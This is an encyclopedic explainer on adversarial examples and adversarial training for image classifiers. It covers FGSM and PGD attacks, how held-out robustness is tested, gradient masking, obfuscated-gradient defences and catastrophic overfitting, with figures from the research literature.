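# Adversarial training, held-out adversarial examples and the low-probability hypothesis

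## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed within set limits so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true label stays the same. In adversarial training, a defence against such inputs, the developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it the right label for each altered input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one.

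Researchers study how far adversarial training protects a model against adversarial examples it never trained on. They also study why adversarial examples exist, and in particular whether it is because they lie where natural data have very little probability, as the paper that named them suggested in passing.

The problem is older than that 2013 paper. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces attacks of this kind to 1988, and to work in 2004 on fooling the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently worked out how to construct the inputs by following gradients. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) used the method to test the security of several common classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) applied it to deep networks for images and coined the term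 "adversarial examples".

### The classifier and its gradients

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, x, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Its parameters, θ, determine which probabilities it returns. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the output is when the correct class is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to y. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero.

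Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ and moves θ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The same method can compute the gradient with respect to the image x. This input gradient, ∇ₓL, has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), describes an attack as training with the roles exchanged, where the attacker holds the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

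Three datasets recur in the experiments. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, usually sorted into 1,000 classes, and current classifiers commonly take its images at 224 by 224 pixels.

### Budgets, norms and threat models

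*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. Given a natural input x and a measure of distance D, an input x′ is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. Many researchers also require that the model classified x correctly, since otherwise the attack has achieved nothing.

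For images, D is normally a norm of the perturbation δ = x′ − x. Two norms dominate:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, max |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²).

A budget of "8/255 in ℓ∞" is common in work on CIFAR-10. Image files usually store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every value up or down by at most eight levels. A value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108, a shift of about 3% of the full range. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by eight levels gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of that size could use nearly all of it to turn one black pixel white, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

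The definition assumes, without checking the true label, that a small change under D cannot alter what the image shows. Whether that holds depends on ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey. They therefore concluded from a reported accuracy of 70% at a budget of 0.7 that the attack was weak. For very small changes, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a classifier should not respond to differences finer than 1/255, the smallest step an image file can record. They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with a perturbation about the size of that step.

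The budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows. The goal may be any wrong answer or, in a targeted attack, a particular one. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. An attacker without access to the target can still use a transfer attack, which involves computing adversarial examples on a substitute model and trying them on the target. This often works because models trained separately on the same task share many of their mistakes.

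Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded threat models match real attackers poorly. A malware author, for example, can change a file by any amount as long as the program still does its harm. They argue that small norms are still worth studying because the limits are precise enough to test and a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under looser ones. A model that is robust under tight limits may still fail under looser ones, so a robustness result for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 applies only to that budget.

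### The search for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues set no budget in advance. For an image x with m pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they chose a wrong label l and looked for the shortest perturbation r that produced it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here f(x) is the label that the network assigns to x. The last condition, the box constraint, keeps the result a valid image. Solving the problem exactly is hard, so they replaced the demand for label l with a penalty:

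minimise c·|r| + L(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss is now computed for the wrong label, so lowering it moves the network's output towards that label. The constant c sets how heavily the size of r counts. They ran L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that estimates the function's curvature from recent gradients, with different values of c to search for a small r that still changed the label. With a convex loss this would find the true minimum, but a neural network's loss is not convex, so the result is approximate and a smaller change may exist.

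The approximation produced an adversarial example for every network and every image tested, and each was hard to tell from the original by eye. On MNIST, perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but about half were still classified correctly, so the direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size.

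### The fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS needs many gradient computations for each image. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near x. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ. When each |δᵢ| is at most ε, every term is largest when δᵢ equals ε times the sign of gᵢ. Only the sign of gᵢ matters, so each pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by the full ε. The predicted increase in the loss is ε Σ|gᵢ|. If the ℓ2 norm of δ is limited to ε instead, the same reasoning gives a step of length ε in the direction of g.

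A linear classifier with four inputs illustrates the arithmetic. Its score is z = w·x. It assigns class +1 when z is positive and class −1 when z is negative, and the probability of class +1 is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). In this example, the true class is +1 and ε is 0.05.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 3 | −2 | 1 | −4 |
| Original x | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
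| Input gradient | −1.28 | +0.85 | −0.43 | +1.70 |
| FGSM change | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Attacked x′ | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The original score is 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.3, so the classifier is right and gives the correct class a probability of 57%. After the step, the score is 1.35 − 0.9 + 0.55 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the answer is wrong, and the loss rises from 0.55 to 0.80. The score falls by 0.5, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.05 × 10), and no other perturbation within the budget lowers it further. Raising all four inputs by 0.05 would lower the score by only 0.1 and leave the answer correct. Any ε above 0.03 can flip the answer for this input, so a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, is just enough.

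Classifiers of real images have hundreds or thousands of inputs, and the sum of their absolute weights tends to grow with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues started from this observation in proposing a linear explanation for adversarial examples in general. They trained a linear classifier to tell the digits 3 and 7 apart. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images perturbed with an FGSM step of 0.25.

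### Projected gradient descent

For a linear classifier FGSM is exact. A deep network bends, and a gradient measured at x can be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, therefore applied FGSM repeatedly with a small step, measuring the gradient afresh each time and clipping the result back into the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues identified this procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method of constrained optimisation, and started it from a random point within the budget:

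xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. In ℓ∞, Π clips each value to between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε, where xᵢ is the corresponding value in the original image. (The name includes "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as descending the negative loss.) They took seven steps of 2 levels within a budget of 8 for CIFAR-10, and forty steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3 for MNIST. Both sets of steps add up to more than the budget, so the search can reach the boundary and then move along it.

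PGD's extra steps make it a stronger attack than FGSM. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 95.2% on clean images, 32.7% under FGSM and 3.5% under 20-step PGD, with both attacks using a perturbation budget of 8/255.

PGD can stop at a local maximum of the loss and miss a worse input elsewhere in the budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, but their final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The team conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The experiment supports that conjecture for the networks they examined, though it cannot rule out isolated maxima that gradient methods rarely reach. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still describes PGD as the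 standard reference attack for ℓ∞ robustness.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of E [ max over δ, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E stands for the average over images x and labels y from the data distribution, the probability distribution that natural inputs are assumed to follow. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice the developer alternates between them:

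```
initialise θ
repeat until training ends:
    draw a batch of images x with labels y
    x_adv = x + random noise within the budget
    repeat K times:                              # attack the current model
        x_adv = x_adv + α · sign(gradient of L(θ, x_adv, y) in x_adv)
        clip x_adv to the budget around x and to valid pixel values
    θ = θ − η · gradient of L(θ, x_adv, y) in θ    # update on the result
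```

Here η is the learning rate. With K = 7, each update takes eight gradient computations instead of the one in ordinary training, and this extra computation is the method's main drawback.

The last line treats the attacked images as fixed data, although they depend on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this. If a single perturbation δ* maximises the loss, then the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to θ equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*, with δ* held fixed. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Common networks are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so Mądry and colleagues also relied on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. A low loss under PGD is still weaker than the guarantee in the formula, because PGD can only underestimate the worst case.

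The developer has to regenerate the examples because each one is computed from the model's parameters at the time, which training then changes. Suppose training changes the second weight of the four-input classifier from −2 to +2. The stored perturbation, which raises the second input, now lowers the score by only 0.3. A new FGSM step, which lowers that input, lowers the score by the full 0.5. A model trained only on the stored perturbation could learn to withstand it and remain vulnerable to the new one.

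### From a pool of examples to PGD training

Szegedy and colleagues already renewed their adversarial examples gradually, by keeping a pool of them and continually replacing a random part with new ones. They mixed this pool into the MNIST training set. A small network with two hidden layers trained this way had an error rate below 1.2% on ordinary test images. A network of the same size had an error rate of 1.6% with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) alone, and around 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Accuracy improved only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer, kept a separate pool for each, and used the perturbed outputs to train the layers above. The experiment showed that adversarial examples could improve general accuracy, but it did not establish whether the network had become harder to attack.

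FGSM required little enough computation to generate new adversarial examples for every training batch. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on a clean image and the loss on its FGSM version, which they recomputed at every step using the current parameters. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) objected that such mixtures were heuristics, with no analysis showing that the resulting classifier was robust. They formulated the min-max objective for neural networks two years before Mądry and colleagues. They also trained on adversarial images alone, but still found those images with a one-step linear approximation.

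Kurakin and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet in 2016, replacing 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions. They found that a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that ε, so they drew a new ε at random for each image, up to 16 pixel levels. Networks trained on one-step examples remained vulnerable to multi-step attacks. Training on multi-step examples did not help, and they guessed that much larger models might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues supported part of that guess in 2017. When trained on PGD examples, their smallest MNIST networks gave every image the same label, while larger ones learned to resist PGD substantially.

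The PGD training recipe has changed little since it was introduced. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, a 2026 paper on defending one model at several perturbation budgets, still uses PGD training as a baseline. The four main ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were adversarially trained with three PGD steps at a budget of 4/255. NIST lists adversarial training among three classes of defence that have held up against stronger attacks, but notes that it takes extra computing time and usually loses some accuracy on clean images.

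## What counts as a held-out adversarial example

In ordinary machine learning, a held-out example is one that the developer kept out of training. This definition is ambiguous for adversarial examples, because a tester can replace one part of the attack and keep the others as they were in training. The choice of which part to replace can greatly affect the measured accuracy. In 2017, the same network had an accuracy of 86% under one such test and 46% under another.

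### What a tester can hold out

Consider a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with seven-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. A tester might hold out:

- the clean input, by running the same seven-step attack on test images
- the random start or the number of steps, by restarting the attack several times or letting it run for 20 steps
- the source model, by computing the perturbations on a different network and transferring them
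- the attack algorithm, by using a search that works differently from PGD
- the threat model, by allowing larger changes or changes of another kind, such as rotations

A single new random start adds little to a test, because training already draws a new one each time it returns to an image. A new algorithm may also be nearly the same as an existing one. Carlini and colleagues give the example of iterated FGSM, which adds little to a test with PGD. They also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, even if it is the strongest one known, because training has tuned the model against it.

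Attacks that use no gradients differ more from PGD. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used one called SPSA, which estimates the slope by comparing the model's outputs at pairs of nearby points. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 47% accurate under PGD and 51% accurate under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images, so the held-out algorithm found almost no new failures in this network.

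In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) held out the source model, transferring attacks from "holdout models" that had played no part in training the target.

A held-out threat model is a different case because the developer may never have claimed robustness to it. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a developer claims a defence withstands ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack with a small ℓ∞ budget is useful research but does not break the defence.

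### Transfer between undefended networks

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues tested how well adversarial examples work on models that weren't used to make them. They took six undefended MNIST classifiers, computed for each the small distortions that brought its accuracy on the training images to zero, and ran the other five on the distorted images.

How often a model misclassified images distorted for another model varied widely. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units each misclassified 20.3% of the images distorted for a similar network with 200 units per layer, but the 200-unit network misclassified only 6.6% of the images distorted for the 100-unit network. The 100-unit network misclassified 2% of the images distorted for a linear classifier with weak weight decay, and 48.1% of those distorted for one with very strong weight decay. The distortions in the second case were more than twice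 as large (0.14 against 0.062, root-mean-square), but larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.3, made the 100-unit network misclassify only 5% of images.

A second experiment held out the training data as well. The team split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second, then distorted test images for each network. A and C had the same architecture, and B had a different one. The first figure in each table cell is the error rate with the original distortions, of about 0.06. The second is the error rate after the team scaled the same distortions up to 0.1.

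| Images distorted for | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100%, 100% | 26.2%, 98% | 5.9%, 43% |
| B | 6.25%, 96% | 100%, 100% | 5.1%, 22% |
| C | 8.2%, 27% | 8.2%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| None (random noise) | 2.2%, 2.6% | 2.6%, 2.8% | 2.4%, 2.7% |

All three networks misclassified about 2% of clean test images. Compared with that baseline, the original distortions transferred weakly, probably because the search stopped as soon as the source network's answer changed, and another network's boundary may be in a slightly different place. The stretched distortions transferred far better than noise of the same size, even between networks that shared no training images.

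Szegedy and colleagues used "cross-training-set generalization" to mean that adversarial examples also fool networks trained on different data. In work on defences, by contrast, generalisation usually means that a network withstands new adversarial examples.

Network C also shows that a transferred set can make a network look much more robust than it is. C had no defence, but it correctly classified 94.1% of the images distorted for A. Distortions of about the same size, computed for C itself, reduced its accuracy to zero.

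### A stored file and a fresh attack

An ordinary test set can estimate a model's error because its images do not depend on the model. With 10,000 images, the measured error will usually be within one percentage point of the true error on images of that kind. A stored file of adversarial examples supports the same inference, but only for other images perturbed in the same way against the same source model. It does not measure error against an attacker who has access to the finished model and searches for inputs that model gets wrong.

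The file also contains very few of the images that the perturbation budget allows. With a limit of eight levels up or down, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can usually take 17 settings, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible images for each clean one. A robust model has to classify all of them correctly, but the file holds only one. Any image in the file that the model misclassifies is a real adversarial example and proves that the model isn't robust, but classifying the whole file correctly leaves nearly all the possible images untested.

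The clearest cases come from developers who retrain a model once on a stored set of adversarial examples. *Deep Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2020) reports that a retrained network resisted 92.0% of the examples made for its predecessor. The network had trained on those examples, so none of them were held out. When the researchers attacked the retrained network directly, they easily found new adversarial examples. *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024) reports the same pattern, with about 90% success against the known examples, and calls the method "a never-ending defense" because each retrained model needs another round. Testing a model from ordinary adversarial training on held-out examples also requires a new attack on the final model.

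According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the tester designs such an attack after the developer has completely specified the defence, with full knowledge of how the defence works and constrained only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the tester has to start again. The paper compares a final attack of this kind to evaluating an ordinary model on its test data.

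The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same defence. The winning defence in a 2017 competition used a denoiser, a network trained to remove perturbations before classification. Entrants wrote their attacks without access to the defences, and the winner's average accuracy over all the attacks was 95.3%. Tramèr and colleagues report that its accuracy fell as low as 11.8% on some individual attacks. Uesato and colleagues rebuilt the defence for ImageNet and measured 75% accuracy on examples transferred from the undefended classifier. When they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, accuracy fell to 0% at the same budget of two pixel levels.

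A stored file is a fair test when the attacker cannot access the model. *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set up a contest on those terms. The organisers published the training code and architecture of an adversarially trained network but kept its weights secret, and entrants submitted perturbed copies of the 10,000 MNIST test images. The best file lowered the network's accuracy to 92.76%. The organisers then released the weights. One run of 100-step PGD lowered accuracy to 92.52%, about the same as the best file, and 50 restarts lowered it to 89.62%. By 2021 the best attack had lowered it to 88.00%.

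The difference was larger in a second contest, *cifar10 challenge* (2017), which the same team ran for CIFAR-10. The best file of adversarial examples made without the model's weights reduced its accuracy to 63.39%. With the weights, 20-step PGD reduced it to 47.04%, and by August 2018 a stronger attack had reduced it to 44.71%.

### Three gaps between training and test

Four error rates describe what each test measures. Suppose a developer has trained a model with a particular attack and budget.

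- E₁ is the error on training inputs under the training attack.
- E₂ is the error on new inputs under the training attack.
- E₃ is the error on new inputs under the worst change within the training budget.
- E₄ is the error on new inputs under the worst change that a real attacker could make without altering the true label.

Then

E₄ = E₁ + (E₂ − E₁) + (E₃ − E₂) + (E₄ − E₃)

Robust test error equals robust training error plus separate gaps for new inputs, a stronger search and changes outside the training budget. The equation holds because terms cancel, and it is useful for showing which terms a given test leaves out.

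The new-input gap is familiar from ordinary machine learning, but it tends to be much larger under attack. The search gap cannot be negative, because any input on which the training attack succeeds is also an error under the worst change. Uesato and colleagues call the corresponding difference in loss a model's "obscurity" to an attack. They point out that loss measured with one attack is biased downwards, unlike ordinary test loss, which is an unbiased estimate.

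Attacks miss some adversarial examples partly because they maximise a loss rather than the error itself. Suppose there are three classes, and one perturbation leads the model to give the right class a probability of 35% and the others 33% and 32%. The model's answer is still right, with a loss of 1.05. Another perturbation gives the right class 45% and a wrong class 55%, which makes the answer wrong even though the loss is only 0.80. An attack that keeps the perturbation with the higher loss misses this adversarial example.

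The last gap exists because the budget stands in for the true set of allowed changes. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) defines that set as everything a person would still label the same way. Nobody can write the set down, so testers use a small ball around the image, which covers only part of it. The paper gives an example of a two-class model that makes no errors inside the ball but has the worst possible error on the true set. Dai (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, treats the gap as one between a "source" threat model, known during training, and a stronger "target" one that appears at test time. Dai's bound relates the size of the gap to how far the network's internal features can move when the attacker changes the input.

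| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Stored examples that the model trained on | None of the gaps |
| Training attack on new inputs | The new-input gap, after subtracting E₁ |
| More steps, more restarts or a new algorithm, on the same inputs and budget | A lower bound on the search gap |
| Examples transferred from another model | A lower bound on E₃, often a loose one |
| A larger budget or another kind of change | An estimate of the gap outside the budget |

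The MNIST network in Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper had a test error of 6.8% under its training attack, 40-step PGD. The error rose to 8.2% with 100 steps, 9.6% with 40 steps and 20 restarts, and 10.7% with 100 steps and 20 restarts, so the search gap was at least 3.9 points. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated each digit by 20 degrees before attacking the same model, the error was about 35%, although the model made few errors on the rotated digits without the attack.

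No one can compute E₃ exactly for a large network, so testers estimate it with the strongest search available, now often AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as an error if any of the attacks succeeds on it, which gives a tighter bound than reporting the error rate of the most successful attack.

### One-step training and its hidden search gap

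In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues reported the first large gain from adversarial training. They trained maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, on MNIST with FGSM at a step of 0.25. Error on clean test images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78%. They used the error on attacked validation images to decide when to stop training the larger network, because the error on clean ones had stopped changing.

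Adversarial training had a much bigger effect on adversarial examples, cutting error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on two kinds of random noise of the same maximum size still had FGSM errors of 86.2% and 90.4%, so the benefit came from training on the worst directions. When the adversarially trained network did misclassify an attacked image, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

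The 17.9% error rate comes from a fresh attack on the finished model, but with the same algorithm and budget as in training. Goodfellow and colleagues also held out the source model by testing the adversarially trained network on examples computed on the original network, which produced an error rate of 19.6%. The original network misclassified 40.9% of the examples computed on the adversarially trained one.

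The transferred examples did slightly better than the fresh ones, which is odd. An attacker with full access could have used them too, so E₃ was at least 19.6% and the search gap at least 1.7 points. Carlini and colleagues treat such a reversal as a warning of gradient masking, where misleading gradients keep the attack from finding adversarial examples that exist.

Later experiments with multi-step attacks found far larger search gaps after one-step training. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a version of FGSM that starts from a random point. Its accuracy was above 90% under that attack and 18.0% under 20-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' wide FGSM-trained network classified 95.1% of FGSM examples correctly and 0.0% of PGD examples. Goodfellow and colleagues gave no result for a multi-step attack, so their 17.9% error rate is best read as E₂. E₃ is unknown and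 may be much higher.

Tramèr and colleagues found the same reversal on ImageNet. A network trained on one-step examples had an error of 22.0% on clean images, 26.6% under its own one-step attack, and 40.8% under the worst of 20 attacks transferred from holdout models. Adding examples computed on other, fixed networks to the training data reduced the transferred error to about 34%. For a larger network, the same change reduced it from 34.5% to 27.0%.

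They also gave a theoretical reason to expect such gains to carry over to new sources. Let R̂ be the model's average loss on N training examples made by several fixed attackers, and R* its expected loss against a future one. With probability at least 1 − p,

|R̂ − R*| ≤ disc + 2R_N + O(√(ln(1/p)/N))

R_N measures how flexible the class of models is. Both R_N and the last term shrink towards zero as N grows, but the discrepancy, disc, does not. For each training attacker, there is a largest amount by which any two models' rate of agreement changes between that attacker and the future one, and disc is the average of these amounts. More data therefore helps with new inputs, but not with an attacker who behaves differently from those in training. An attacker who adapts to the finished model can behave very differently, and the networks trained this way remained vulnerable to multi-step white-box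 attacks.

### PGD training under different tests

Training on PGD examples closed most of the search gap that one-step training had left, but the result still depended on the attack used to test the network. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD and attacked it in several ways, always on test images with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%.

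| Model on which the attack ran | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on clean images | 85.6% | 86.0% | not reported |
| Independently trained robust copy | 67.0% | 64.2% | not reported |
| The network itself | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

In the middle column, the attack, budget and images stay the same and only the source model changes, yet accuracy ranges over 36 points. Perturbations from the ordinary copy lowered the network's accuracy by barely one point from its clean level. Those from the robust copy lowered it much more, which fits Carlini and colleagues' advice to transfer from a model as similar to the target as possible. The drop from 50.0% to 45.8% is a lower bound on the search gap. This drop of about four points is small compared with the 95 points for the FGSM-trained network.

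Mądry and colleagues also transferred PGD examples between all pairs of their CIFAR-10 networks. The wide FGSM-trained network, which had 0% accuracy under a direct PGD attack, correctly classified 56.5% of the examples from an ordinary wide network and 71.6% of those from a PGD-trained one. Among the transferred examples, only those from a second FGSM-trained wide network reduced its accuracy to zero. It would have looked more robust than the PGD-trained network if both had been tested only on examples from a PGD-trained source, because the PGD-trained network classified 64.2% of such examples correctly.

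## How robustness is measured and overestimated

An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so a model's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing the true figure is NP-hard for norm budgets, even for a single-layer network, so no known method computes it quickly for every network.

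A certificate proves that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer for a particular image. The share of images with both a correct answer and a certificate is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, report both for an MNIST network at a budget of 0.3. The certified share was 93.32% and the accuracy left after their attacks was 93.96%, a gap of 0.64 points. The gap is usually much wider, because certificates tend to badly underestimate a network's robustness unless it was trained for certification. Certificates also depend on the software that checks them. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of evaluation methods, cites work that found bugs in three established verifiers.

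*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that refuting a certificate takes different evidence from refuting a reported robust accuracy. One adversarial example inside the certified budget refutes a certificate. A developer who reports 60% robust accuracy has conceded that the model fails on 40% of images, so a critic has to run a better attack on many images and show that the accuracy is below 60%.

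### Label leaking and masked gradients

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on FGSM images and got a misleading result. The network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of FGSM images with a budget of eight pixel levels. FGSM computes its gradient from the true label, so the pattern it adds depends on that label. The network had apparently learned to recognise the pattern, an effect they called label leaking.

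Label leaking disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with a one-step attack that pushes the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, without using the true label. Accuracy under that attack was 73.4%, against 77.3% on clean images. The multi-step version of the attack reduced the accuracy of a network trained this way to 3.0%, barely better than the 1.8% of an undefended one. Kurakin and colleagues also rechecked the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained with FGSM and found at most 79 leaked labels in 10,000 test images, too few to have distorted the earlier results much.

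Gradient masking, in which misleading gradients keep the attack from finding adversarial examples, is a more common fault. Rounding alone can cause it. Suppose a two-class network's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, are 2 for the right class and 0 for the wrong one. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right class. Here 1 − p is about 0.12. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but 1 − p becomes about 10⁻⁸⁷. That is too small for the 32-bit numbers common in deep learning, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

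Croce and Hein found this fault in a published CIFAR-10 network. A strong version of PGD using the cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 79.67%, while a combination of attacks lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective.

### The 2018 study of obfuscated gradients

Some defences mask gradients by design, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and the other partially, under the threat model each defence's developers had chosen.

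In some defences, a processing step had no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row as it was, and the derivative is zero. The team's answer was Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but computes the gradient as if the awkward step were a smooth function that behaves similarly. If a step g returns roughly the image it receives, as JPEG compression does, the attacker can treat its derivative as 1:

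∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" attacked thermometer encoding by replacing each jump from zero to one with a ramp. Accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031 fell from 50% to 0%. For the version with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that PGD training achieved without the encoding. The developers had trained against a weak attack, and the network had not learned to resist a stronger one.

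Other defences used randomness, so a gradient from one run reflected only one random draw. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws. One defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its developers dismissed an attack over a larger set of resizing and padding patterns as computationally impossible. Their strongest attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 32.8%, while an attack using EOT reduced it to zero.

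In the remaining cases, the defence passed the image through a long loop of computation, and the gradient vanished or exploded during backpropagation. An attacker can sometimes write the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, and then search over z without differentiating through the loop. Both defences of this type used a generative model to clean the image before classifying it. PixelDefend fell to 9% accuracy under BPDA, and Defense-GAN, which was only partly broken, kept 55%.

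The other two of the nine were PGD training and a variant of it. The team could not reduce the accuracy of either below the reported level.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A network can also come to mask its gradients during training, without anyone having designed it to. FGSM training is attractive because it needs two gradient computations per update, where seven-step PGD training needs eight. But Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, described runs in which accuracy under PGD suddenly dropped to 0%, even on the training images. They named this catastrophic overfitting. (Robust overfitting, a slower decline that also affects PGD training, is a different effect.)

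FGSM finds the worst change only while the loss is nearly linear across the budget. Training then lowers the loss at the single point FGSM produces. This can happen because the network becomes robust throughout the budget, or because the loss bends so that the gradient at the clean image leads to a harmless point while worse points remain elsewhere. If the loss bends, FGSM images become easy and the training loss stays low. The network is then in effect training on clean images, and the training loss can stay low without the network regaining robustness.

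Wong and colleagues' remedies were to start FGSM from a random point and to stop training when PGD accuracy on a small batch collapsed. They suspected that the random start worked by making the attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, offered a simpler explanation. Plain FGSM moves each of the d pixel values by ε, so the perturbation has length ε√d. A random start makes the perturbation shorter on average, and FGSM's linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over shorter distances. They also found that the collapse returned at larger ε, even with a random start.

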